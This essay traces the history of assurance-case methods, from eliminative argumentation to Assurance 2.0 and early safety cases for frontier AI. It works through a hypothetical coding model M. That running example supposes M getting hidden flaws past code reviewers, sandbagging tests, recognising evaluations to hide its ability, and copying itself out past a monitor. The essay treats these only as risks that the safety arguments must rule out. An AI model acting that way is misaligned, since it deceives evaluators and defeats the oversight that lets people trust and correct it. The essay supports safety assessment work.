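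## 2012 to 2015: building confidence by eliminating doubts

Eliminative argumentation is a method for building confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one. It comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out the theory in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), and in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) they added a diagram for recording doubts. Their 2015 report, *Eliminative Argumentation*, describes the notation developed from this diagram.

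### From Bacon to Pollock

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false, a method philosophers call eliminative induction. In the twentieth century L. Jonathan Cohen turned it into a measure. If someone has thought of n reasons to doubt a hypothesis and eliminated i of them, its "Baconian probability" is i out of n.

The reasons for doubt come from the study of defeasible reasoning, in which true premises support a conclusion but do not guarantee it. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1958 that formal logic misrepresents everyday arguments, because most of them are of this kind. Goodenough and colleagues write such an argument as

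if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

Here E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the exceptions are defeaters. The dots are part of the formula because nobody has the complete list of exceptions.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining ones. Only a rebutting defeater would show that the claim is false, but the method treats all three alike because each is a reason not to rely on the argument.

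### The notation

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2024) summarises the rules of the 2015 notation. The notation's main parts have fixed forms of wording, which make it easy to see what each doubt attacks.

| Part | What it is | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is true or false | A full sentence |
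| Evidence | Data, with an interpretation | "[Report, log, etc.] showing that …" |
| Inference rule | The step from one part to another | "If …, then …" |
| Rebutting defeater | A doubt about a claim | "Unless …" |
| Undermining defeater | A doubt about evidence | "But …" |
| Undercutting defeater | A doubt about an inference rule | "Unless …" |
| Terminator | A mark that ends a branch | "Assumed OK" or "Is OK" |

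Each inference rule either uses evidence to eliminate a doubt (a "defeater") or uses the elimination of doubts to support a claim. Evidence therefore supports a claim only by eliminating doubts, whereas in GSN it can support a claim directly.

The terminator "Assumed OK" marks a doubt whose answer the author considers too obvious to need more argument. The terminator "Is OK" marks an inference rule that is true by definition, so no undercutting defeater is possible.

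### Doubting the tests of M

M's team could use the method on one part of its sabotage argument, the claim that M cannot get a hidden flaw past the company's code reviewers.

1. **Doubt the claim.** The team asks what would show the claim to be false, and writes "Unless M got a hidden flaw past the reviewers when testers told it to try." To eliminate this, it cites a test report showing that M got no hidden flaw past them in 200 attempts. The step from the report to the eliminated doubt is true by definition, so the team marks it "Is OK".
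2. **Doubt the evidence.** The report may be wrong. The team writes "But the testers used an earlier version of M" and "But the testers overlooked attempts that succeeded."
3. **Doubt the inference.** The team is relying on the rule "If M got no hidden flaw past the reviewers in the tests, then it cannot get one past them in use." It thinks of three exceptions: the attempts were much shorter than M's real tasks, the reviewers were unusually careful because they knew about the test, or M failed on purpose.
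4. **Repeat.** Whatever the team offers against a doubt is itself a claim or a piece of evidence, and the team doubts it in turn.

Suppose the team now finds answers to three of the five doubts:

| Doubt | Answer | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of M | Records show that testers used the current version | Yes |
| Overlooked successes | A second team rescored the attempts and found none | Yes |
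| Attempts too short | None yet | No |
| Reviewers knew about the test | Testers mixed the attempts into ordinary work without telling them | Yes |
| M failed on purpose | None yet | No |

Someone could still ask whether the version records are accurate. If the team finds that doubt too far-fetched to pursue, it writes "Assumed OK" and ends the branch. Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubting could in principle go on forever, but they stop when no further doubt is credible. They also find it helpful to list the doubts at each level before deciding how to eliminate them, so that the doubts determine which evidence the team needs.

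### What the count measures

Confidence in the claim about M's reviewers is now 3|5, read as "three out of five". Goodenough and colleagues count only the doubts nearest the ends of the branches, so the first doubt, that M got a flaw past the reviewers in the tests, does not count separately from the five more specific doubts that replaced it.

A score of 2|4 does not reduce to 1|2 as a fraction would, because a claim at 2|4 has two doubts remaining and a claim at 1|2 has only one. A score of 0|5 would mean that the team had eliminated none of the five doubts, which does not show that the claim is false.

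Goodenough and colleagues use a small program made of four blocks of code to show how much this measure differs from ordinary probability. The errors they look for make a block fail every time it runs. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, the program is free of them with probability 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before any testing. A single successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this only to 0.999. Baconian confidence, counting only the doubts about the blocks, rises from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think this better explains why the test should increase confidence. But a company deciding whether to use M also wants to know how likely severe harm is. Goodenough and colleagues would put that probability into the claim itself, for example "The system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then count the doubts about that claim.

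Once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt, Goodenough and colleagues would not raise the score for running 30,000. If M's testers ran 2,000 short attempts instead of 200, the score would still be 3|5, because neither of the remaining doubts concerns the number of attempts.

Suppose a reviewer of the safety case raises two more doubts. M might spread a flaw over several changes that each look harmless, and the company's code reviewers might come to trust M after a few months and check its work less carefully. The score moves from 3|5 to 3|7. It looks worse even though M hasn't changed and the team now knows more about its argument, so a team that wanted a good score could get one by not looking for doubts.

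A published example has the same problem. In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues examine the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They support it with an expert review and with logs that show no user errors, and reach 4|6. The two remaining doubts are whether the logs cover typical users and typical conditions of use. An author who had thought only of the expert review would have scored 2|2, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence.

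They answer that the second number "is not so interesting". They want readers to decide which of the remaining doubts matter and work on those. This makes the list more useful than the score, since the number of remaining doubts about M has also gone up, from two to four.

### Objections to the measure

M's team would probably worry more about M failing on purpose than about a version mix-up, but each counts as one doubt in the score. Goodenough and colleagues concede that a score should reflect how likely or important each doubt is, but in 2012 they left this to a future report.

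The score also depends on how the author divides the argument. The four-block program has two possible paths, and the single test follows one of them. If the author argues that no path contains an error, the same test gives 1|2 instead of 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues reply that nobody should compare scores from different arguments, and that one doubt remains either way. A regulator who followed this rule could not use the scores to rank two companies' safety cases or to set a minimum for every case.

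Even within one argument, the theory doesn't define how much confidence eliminating a doubt adds, as Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) point out in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* They also describe a disagreement about whether it should add any. On one view, answering a doubt only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised it. On the other, the author deserves some credit for finding and answering it. If M's team answered both of its reviewer's new doubts and reached 5|7, its case would be stronger than it was at 3|5 only on the second view.

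No score takes account of doubts that nobody has listed. Goodenough and colleagues compare this to hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to find every hazard, and say that the best anyone can do is identify as many doubts as is reasonable and practicable. They observe that engineers always decide at some point that they have considered enough, and argue that their method lets reviewers see this decision. That is a good reason to write the doubts down, but it does not justify calling n|n total confidence, least of all for M, whose abilities nobody can fully describe. Researchers have since tried to find more doubts by having language models propose them, as Viger (2025) describes in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*.

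Engineers can raise and answer doubts without using the score. BlackBerry QNX used the method for its 2018 certification, after years of combining GSN with Bayesian networks, and describes its approach as "still not quantitative". Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. The interviewees' most common ways of assessing confidence included raising and answering defeaters, peer review and checklists, and they preferred methods that did not involve numbers.

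### The argument for CERN's Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring. A beam that strays from its path can damage the machine, so a protection system is designed to divert the beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds of a failure. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) presented an eliminative argument for this system. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) then examined the resources spent on the argument and what the work had uncovered.

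A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety company, built the argument from public documents about a system that was already running. It took them 91.9 working days. The version that Viger and colleagues describe has 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 items of evidence.

In one branch, the claim is that a subsystem will take less than 100 microseconds to pass on the signal to remove the beams. Four doubts are attached to this claim, one for each foreseen way the signal could be blocked or delayed. One is that damage to the transmission lines might block the signal. A document about the design eliminated this doubt. The lines carry a continuous signal while all is well, and the system removes the beams when that signal disappears, so broken lines would trigger a removal.

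Considering doubts also exposed links between subsystems. The engineers could show that the graphite block and its related equipment would safely absorb a normal beam, but they might not safely absorb an unusually dense one, and other subsystems control the density. The team recorded this possibility as a defeater and met regularly to look for similar links between branches of the argument. Greenwell and colleagues had found that a safety case for European airspace omitted a similar problem, the handover of aircraft between regions.

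Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and agreed that 104 of the 105 doubts were relevant. The public documents at least partly addressed 94 of these and did not detail the other ten. Millet and colleagues had described ten of the doubts as unmitigated risks in the system, and said CERN's experts had confirmed them. Viger and colleagues claim only that ten doubts were missing from the public documents they used, which does not show that CERN's engineers had overlooked them.

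Viger and colleagues also calculate that their team identified 94% of the relevant doubts, or 102 out of 108. CERN's experts agreed with all 102 doubts that the team had labelled as relevant and added six: two that the team had listed but dismissed, three that it had written as claims, and one that was new. The figure measures agreement with experts who were reading a finished argument, so it leaves out any doubt that occurred to neither group. Nobody built a GSN argument from the same documents for comparison, so the ten doubts show that careful engineers found gaps while using eliminative argumentation, but not whether they would have found them without it.

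### Whether the method avoids a top claim

An argument that starts from doubts still needs a top claim, because its authors cannot list doubts until they know what they are doubting. Goodenough and colleagues contrast building an assurance argument, which starts with a single claim and involves gathering evidence about it, with a criminal investigation, in which detectives weigh several suspects against each other. The CERN argument starts with the claim that the protection system protects the collider against damage from beam losses. Its authors divided this claim into four subclaims, one for each subsystem. Millet and colleagues describe the result as a tree with a high-level claim at its root, as in GSN.

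An author who sets out to refute a negative claim still needs a positive claim. For example, when Bloomfield and colleagues draw an eliminative argument in Assurance 2.0, they attach the negative claim to the positive claim it denies.

Eliminative argumentation differs from Kelly's method in how a claim gains support. Under Kelly's steps, the team for M asks what would convince a reader that the reviewers catch hidden flaws, and the 200 failed attempts are an obvious answer. In eliminative argumentation, a successful test doesn't support the claim until the team has said which doubt it removes, and the team must then look for reasons why the test might not remove it.

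Both methods still need a complete list, but they treat possible gaps differently. A GSN author may assume that nothing is missing. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues explicitly state, as an undercutting defeater, that the list of design errors may be incomplete. M's team would have to do the same beneath its top claim by writing "Unless M could cause severe harm in a way that we have not listed." The team would then have to find evidence against that doubt or leave it in the case as a residual doubt.

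## 2020 to 2024: Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 combines a positive argument, which works down from a top claim, with an organised search for doubts. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London and the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, proposed it in 2020. They have since developed a prototype tool for it, called Clarissa, with colleagues at Honeywell and elsewhere.

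Bloomfield and Rushby begin their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, by complaining that assurance is slow and costly and holds back innovation. Their answer is to make it stricter. In an ordinary safety case, the subclaims often only suggest that the parent claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a step inductive and object that it always leaves some doubt unstated, because the subclaims would guarantee the parent claim if nothing were missing. They want each step to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if all its subclaims are.

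An author who believes in the system can easily declare a step deductive, so somebody has to challenge it. The strict standard makes such challenges easier, since a critic can ask how the subclaims could all be true and the parent still false. Outside reviewers can ask this too, but they usually see a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to address such doubts while they build the case, instead of collecting evidence "just in case".

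### Five kinds of step

Authors using Assurance 2.0 build the whole argument from five kinds of step, called blocks. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) reports that the blocks came from an analysis of actual safety cases. The table shows how the team for M, the coding model, might use each block.

| Block | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
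| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "M is safe to use" becomes a claim about six months, one company and a definition of severe harm |
| Substitution | Derives one property from another, or moves from one description of the system to another | "Reviewers catch M's hidden flaws in tests" supports "Reviewers catch M's hidden flaws in real work" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over a list, such as parts, hazards or periods | No severe harm through sabotage, help with attacks or leaked secrets |
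| Calculation | Works out a quantity from other quantities | The number of flaws that slip through, from the number M writes and the share that reviewers miss |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measures | The test report supports "M got no hidden flaw past reviewers in 200 attempts" |

A block generally has a side-claim and always has a written justification. In a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the argument covers them both individually and in combination. In the substitution above, it would be that the tests resemble real work. The side-claim and the subclaims must together entail the parent claim, so a false side-claim undermines the case just as a false subclaim does.

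Near the bottom of the argument, the person writing it separates what the evidence is from what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a request from the US Army Air Force during the Second World War for advice on where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because these figures came only from planes that had survived, they supported the claim that planes could survive heavy damage to the fuselage, not that the fuselage most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no holes.

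The team found that M got no hidden flaw past reviewers in 200 attempts, but it would like to know that M cannot get one past them. A substitution has to connect these two claims, and the team must explain in the substitution's justification why M was not hiding its ability.

### Theories that other cases can reuse

In Assurance 2.0, a justification can cite a theory, which is a separate account of why some method or design works, what it can establish and under what conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the idea with a case by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The argument for Tim is that he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for safe driving, and has nothing in his life that is likely to make him drive worse than usual.

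The father might wonder whether these four points are enough. To settle that inside the argument, the author would have to add so many statistics and studies on young drivers that the argument would be hard to follow. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead have specialists write a theory of safe driving by young men and have other specialists review it. The argument would cite the theory, with side-claims that it is credible and that it applies to Tim. Another family could then use the same theory without reviewing it again.

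Bloomfield and Rushby propose in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) that standards bodies produce theories instead of guidelines. The team for M would want a theory of sabotage testing that covers how long the attempts should last, how to get a model's best effort and what repeated failed attempts can establish. If no accepted theory existed, the team would have to write one and find qualified reviewers.

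### Indefeasibility

Authors using Assurance 2.0 may stop working on a case once it is indefeasible, meaning they are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. They may still have doubts, provided they have examined them and decided to accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby judge whether a case meets this standard from three perspectives.

From the positive perspective, reviewers ask whether the argument fits together and whether each justification and piece of evidence is good enough. From the negative perspective, they look at the doubts raised and how the authors dealt with them. From the last perspective, they ask whether the risks from residual doubts are tolerable.

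Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, defined as likelihood multiplied by consequences. A doubt is significant, and must be removed or reduced, if its risk alone is above the threshold for concern. A doubt is minor if its risk is below the threshold but many such doubts together may exceed it. Ten might be acceptable, for example, but a hundred would not. Doubts are negligible if even many of them together stay below the threshold. Suppose M's team accepts that a tired engineer may occasionally approve a bad change. The risk from one change is minor, but M will make thousands in six months, so their combined risk could exceed the threshold.

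### What an open defeater does to the claims above it

Any claim in an Assurance 2.0 argument is true, false or unsupported, and Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for how a defeater affects these values. Suppose a reviewer attaches the defeater "M could cause severe harm in a way that is not on the list" to the side-claim of M's main decomposition, without yet giving any reasons. The side-claim becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, however good the evidence on sabotage, attacks and leaks is. In GSN, by contrast, experts decide case by case how much of the argument a defeater affects.

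The team can respond in three ways:

- **Refute it.** The team shows that the defeater is false, perhaps by attaching a further defeater to it. The claims above then recover.
- **Sustain it.** Someone supports the defeater with a sound argument, for example that M could manipulate the company's financial trades. The team must then add a subclaim about trading or cut M's access to the trading system.
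- **Accept it.** The team records it as a residual doubt and explains why the risk is tolerable.

A partial answer to a defeater does not resolve it. Bloomfield and colleagues return to their example of the electrician's new light, where the defeater is that the light might soon fail because of the bulb, the switch or the wiring. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED addresses only the first reason. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the defeater remains open and the claim that the light is OK remains unsupported.

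Accepting a doubt has the same logical effect as refuting it, because the rules count an accepted defeater as false. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it looks odd to gain confidence that there are no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some, but they defend the rule on the ground that the safety case's authors have judged the risk insignificant. That is reasonable for an aircraft system built to survive two sensor failures, because engineers have records of how often three occur. But the team for M would have to judge the risk of a kind of harm that nobody has described.

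### Weighing evidence

Before accepting evidence, the author has to consider how well it separates the claim from its opposite. High confidence in a claim after seeing the evidence is not enough, because the author may have been just as confident before. Philosophers have proposed several numerical tests for this, called confirmation measures. Bloomfield and Rushby often use the one that I. J. Good developed from codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

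log [ P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. Because of the logarithm, evidence that is equally likely in both cases scores zero, and evidence against the claim scores below zero.

Suppose C is the claim "M cannot get a hidden flaw past the reviewers" and E is a report of 200 failed attempts. If C is true, the team expects such a report with probability 0.9, because the testers might wrongly score a failure as a success. The team first assumes that M always tries its best. Under that assumption, 200 failures would be unlikely if C were false, and the team gives them a probability of 0.3. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3.

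If M may recognise tests and hide what it can do, a report of 200 failures is quite likely even when C is false, so the team raises the probability of such a report from 0.3 to 0.8. The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. If the team began with 50% confidence in C, the report would raise it to 75% under the first assumption but only to about 53% under the second.

A team that began with 95% confidence would end with 95.5% under the second assumption. If it looked only at the final figure, it might attribute its initial confidence to the tests.

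*Assurance 2.0* contains a similar example without numbers. Engineers want to show that their oracle, which judges test results, works for a new version of a system. Their evidence is that it worked well on the previous version. If the requirements have changed slightly since then, the oracle might have worked just as well on the old version even if it can't judge results against the new requirements. The evidence is then worthless until the engineers know more about how the oracle relates to the requirements.

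Bloomfield and Rushby also use a formula to choose what evidence to collect next. If the author has already accepted E₁, new evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

E₂ therefore supports the claim most when it is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely given both E₁ and the claim. After 200 failed attempts, another 200 failures would be expected anyway, so the ratio would be close to 1. The team would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a search of M's working notes for plans to fail.

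Littlewood and Wright showed that good results can lower confidence, and Good gives a simpler example. A bird-watcher lives in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white raven. The bird-watcher picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. A black raven is about ten times as likely to be picked in the second world, so picking one is evidence that not all ravens are black.

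Bloomfield and Rushby don't require authors to assign numbers to these measures, and they expect most to weigh the evidence informally. Informal weighing suits the argument about M, because the figures of 0.3 and 0.8 are guesses. The team can still use the comparison to see which guess matters, and research into whether M can recognise tests might narrow that guess.

### Adding up the doubts

Probabilities can also pass upward through the argument. If the side-claim and subclaims entail the parent claim, the parent can be false only if at least one of them is false. The doubt about the parent is therefore at most the sum of the doubts below:

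doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(side-claim) + doubt(subclaim₁) + … + doubt(subclaimₙ)

Suppose a claim has ten subclaims, each with confidence 0.99, and a side-claim that is certain. The doubts sum to 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the team can guarantee a confidence of only 0.90 in the claim. If its confidence in the side-claim were 0.80, the guarantee would fall to 0.70. The bound holds whether or not the subclaims are independent. If they are independent, the team can multiply the confidences instead, which gives 0.904 for the ten subclaims.

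The bound is guaranteed only when the subclaims entail the parent claim. *Assurance 2.0* also recommends summing the doubts for steps that are not deductive, but there the parent could be false even if all ten subclaims were certain, because the list might leave something out.

Calculated confidence falls quickly as a case grows. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every claim rests on four others and confidence in each item at the bottom is 0.99. The summed doubt is 0.04 after one layer, 0.16 after two and 0.64 after three. After four, it exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees any confidence in the top claim, and even multiplying the confidences gives only 0.07. A longer argument can still be better, because people may be far more confident in several short steps than in one long one. Bloomfield and Rushby use the totals to find weak branches and to decide where less effort will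 do, and they leave the verdict to human judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby have reason to be cautious, because Patrick Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods failed because they used probability to judge both whether an argument was sound and how much confidence it deserved. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first. That may avoid the problem, but Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tested their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

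A confidence of 0.90 matters because of how they connect a safety case to the rate of failure in use. If the claim is that a system has no critical faults, then

probability of failure = probability of failure if faulty × doubt about the claim

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators gave no credit for a claim that software was free of faults, and had companies test until they could show failure on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence in that claim, tests showing failure on fewer than one in 100 would have been enough, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Bloomfield and Rushby's statistical methods for predicting long periods without failure also need more than 90% confidence, and they concede that this may be hard to reach by adding up doubts. For M, the difficulty starts earlier, because without a full specification it is unclear what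 being free of faults would mean.

### Counter-cases

A counter-case is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. *Assurance 2.0* suggests having a separate team write it, since people with a different viewpoint may raise doubts that the main team did not expect. For M, the separate team would argue that six months of use will cause severe harm. It would need only one strong line of argument to succeed, while the main team has to address every way M could cause such harm.

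The second team can start from the main case. Each claim in it suggests a doubt, and each doubt that the main team says it has dealt with can become a claim for the second team to defend. For example, if the main case claims that the monitoring program stops M when it strays, the second team would have to show how M could stray unnoticed. A team that worked wholly independently might argue along such different lines that few of its doubts applied to the main case. But if the second team stays too close to the main case, its work may have the same gaps, including any missing hazard.

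Teams can also use the technique on a smaller scale. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a team struggling to support a claim should try to support its negation and see what it learns. In 2020 they presented counter-cases as an untested idea, to be evaluated once people used the method.

### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI

Much of Assurance 2.0 assumes that somebody understands why the system works, but its inventors, Bloomfield and Rushby, doubt that anyone understands AI well enough. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they write that a key traditional requirement for computer systems that pose significant risks is near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for AI and machine learning. In a 2025 revision, they explain that testing alone is insufficient when people need very high confidence, so engineers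 must understand the internal design and operation of the critical components.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this to self-driving vehicles. A vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but a perception system based on machine learning builds that model, and from the dependability perspective nobody can assure that the model is accurate.

An alternative is to design the system so that people need to trust the AI very little. Bloomfield and Rushby mention designs in which a highly trustworthy monitor checks a less trusted main system. M's company could run all of M's code behind a simple, conventional program that blocks any change to live systems unless a person has signed it. The safety case would then rest mainly on that program and the people who sign. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a position paper by Bloomfield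 and Rushby (2025), observes that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argues that the opposite is required.

This kind of gate would help most against sabotage. It would do less to stop M from giving an employee the means to carry out an attack, because the danger would lie in the meaning of M's answers. A program able to judge that meaning might have to be a learned model too.

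Bloomfield and Rushby made the case for older engineering methods to AI developers and policymakers at a conference held by the UK AI Safety Institute in Berkeley in November 2024. Their conference paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), examines how experience with systems such as aircraft flight control could support AI safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. They had already written in *Assurance 2.0* that assurance cases worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

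### What strictness costs

Bloomfield and Rushby expect strictness to save money. With only five blocks, authors have fewer choices, and reviewers know what to look for. Theories keep arguments short, and a tool can use them to assemble parts of a case. Teams can also collect less evidence for less critical systems.

But authors must also support every side-claim, weigh evidence against the opposite claim and investigate every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that fully refuting a defeater can be tedious, and let authors mark it as addressed with an explanation instead. They report some success in training engineers and in research projects, but don't compare the method's costs with those of other methods. Theories also save work only after somebody has written them. Aircraft makers can use a theory of software test coverage for decades, but a theory of sabotage testing written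 for M may not fit M's successor.

### Whether claims about AI can entail anything

Evidence about AI is mostly empirical, and no number of tests strictly proves what a model will do next. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize treating everyday arguments as if they were proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride". They reply that a safety case is more structured than a debate, and that only its steps need to be deductive. Its premises may be merely plausible, in which case its conclusion is too.

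An author can make any step deductive by adding a strong enough side-claim. For example, "M failed all 200 attempts" does not imply that M cannot sabotage the company's code. It does if the author adds that M would have succeeded at least once if it could, but that side-claim is then as uncertain as the original step was. The team is no safer, although a reviewer can now see exactly what the team has to believe. When nobody can say what is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby let the author add an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here", as a reminder.

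They accept that some gaps will stay open, and ask for arguments "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They also concede that engineers can never know they have identified every hazard. An argument over hazards therefore shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", which is weaker than showing that the system is safe. The difference is small for an aircraft, because the hazard analysis is well tried. It may be large for M, because its developers learn what it can do mainly by testing. The main decomposition in M's safety argument would then be deductive in form but depend on a guess that no hazard had been missed.

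### When the search for doubts may stop

Under the indefeasibility criterion, authors should stop when no credible doubt remains. Since the same people usually search for doubts and decide which are credible, a team that thinks of few doubts could stop early and believe it had met the criterion. Bloomfield and Rushby also write that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, a standard that no author could meet if it is read literally.

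They answer by comparing the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which engineers judge by the method's record, the reasons for using it and the care people took, rather than by the number of hazards found. They would not judge a search for defeaters by its count either, because an author can inflate the count with trivial variations. This avoids a problem with eliminative argumentation, where scores fall when someone thinks of a new doubt. It also means that a claim to have searched thoroughly has to rest on a recognised method.

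Bloomfield and Rushby propose several ways to find doubts. Because a case is built from only five kinds of block, developers can list the typical doubts about each kind and check every step against the list, perhaps automatically. They can also consult records of past system failures and of fallacies in earlier cases. These methods should catch a forgotten side-claim in M's case. They are less likely to reveal a new way for M to cause harm, because developers have only a short record of failures in systems like M.

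The evaluators also have to agree that the search for doubts is over. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to sign a "sentencing statement" at the end of a review, giving their judgement and reasons. In it, they would declare that they have actively explored doubts and identified what evidence could prove the case wrong. For M, such evidence might be a single hidden flaw that reached the company's live systems, and the evaluators would have to say who is watching for one.

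## 2024 to 2026: the first safety cases for frontier AI and their critics

Bloomfield and Rushby doubted that assurance cases worked well for machine learning, but by 2024 AI safety researchers were working out how to write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential early method. The developer starts from the claim that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, and has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

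### From "no catastrophe" to smaller claims

Clymer and colleagues divide the claim in six steps. They modelled these on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The company that owns M would:

1. Describe the whole system, including every copy of M, the monitoring program and the staff who respond to alarms, and say what use it is deciding on.
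2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, for example that M copies itself to a server outside the company.
3. Justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal M.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one copy of M and its monitor.
5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to bring about one of those outcomes by itself.
6. Argue that subsystems are unlikely to bring one about together.

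Step 5 can involve a calculation. Suppose that when testers tell M to copy itself out, it succeeds in 1% of attempts, the monitor catches it in 40%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the company will shut M down the first time it catches an attempt, the probability that M succeeds before then is

P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)] = 0.01 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.024

This is more than twice 1%, because an unnoticed failure lets M try again. To get the overall risk, the company would multiply this figure by the probability that M ever makes a serious attempt. The formula treats attempts as independent, although M could learn from its failures. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the AI some failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

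Step 6 is meant to catch gaps like the missing handovers in the European airspace case. A thousand copies of M could all attack at once, before staff could learn from a first attempt. Testing so many copies together would be difficult, so Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring what the copies communicate, or measuring how their abilities grow as their number rises.

At the bottom of the structure, the developer can argue that the AI cannot cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would not cause harm even if it could (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe (deference). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as AI became more capable.

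Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues wrote that a finished case should contain a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The arguments divide each objective into subclaims that together imply it. In their sketch, the objective rests on an inability argument, which lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the system has none of them to a dangerous degree. A developer can take the limits on these capabilities from its own safety framework, but must then explain why a system that stays within them is safe enough.

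The idea of safety cases for frontier AI spread quickly, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on them. The institute's researchers and others then published sketches and templates for particular kinds of argument.

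### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument in detail. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best-understood argument for the models of 2024, and cyberattacks because researchers already understood fairly well how AI might contribute to them. M's team could use the template for its subclaim that M will not give an employee the means to carry out a severely harmful attack. In condensed form, it has six steps:

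1. **Divide the overall risk by domain.** The claim that M poses no unacceptable risk becomes separate claims about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The side-claim is that no major domain is missing and that the acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.
2. **Divide the cyberattacks.** An attack is either conventional, using known techniques, or novel. The two are opposites, so this list is complete by definition.
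3. **List risk models for conventional attacks.** A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI helps someone with technical training but little knowledge of security to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as an energy supply. Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
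4. **Choose proxy tasks.** Nobody can let M attack a real power grid, so the team picks safe tasks that call for the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the AI must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The threshold is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' experience.
5. **Choose how to run the tests.** M can work alone, work with human guidance, or assist people whose results the team compares with those of people working without it.
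6. **Report the results and look for hidden ability.** A low score might mean that testers did not get the best out of M, or that M underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The team tries better prompts and tools, trains M further on worked examples of the tasks, and gives outsiders the records to review.

Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters throughout the argument. The table shows the main ones, with the responses they suggest.

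| Part of the argument | Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for novel attacks | Harm could come faster than the developer can respond | None |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer has strong incentives to keep selling the model | None |
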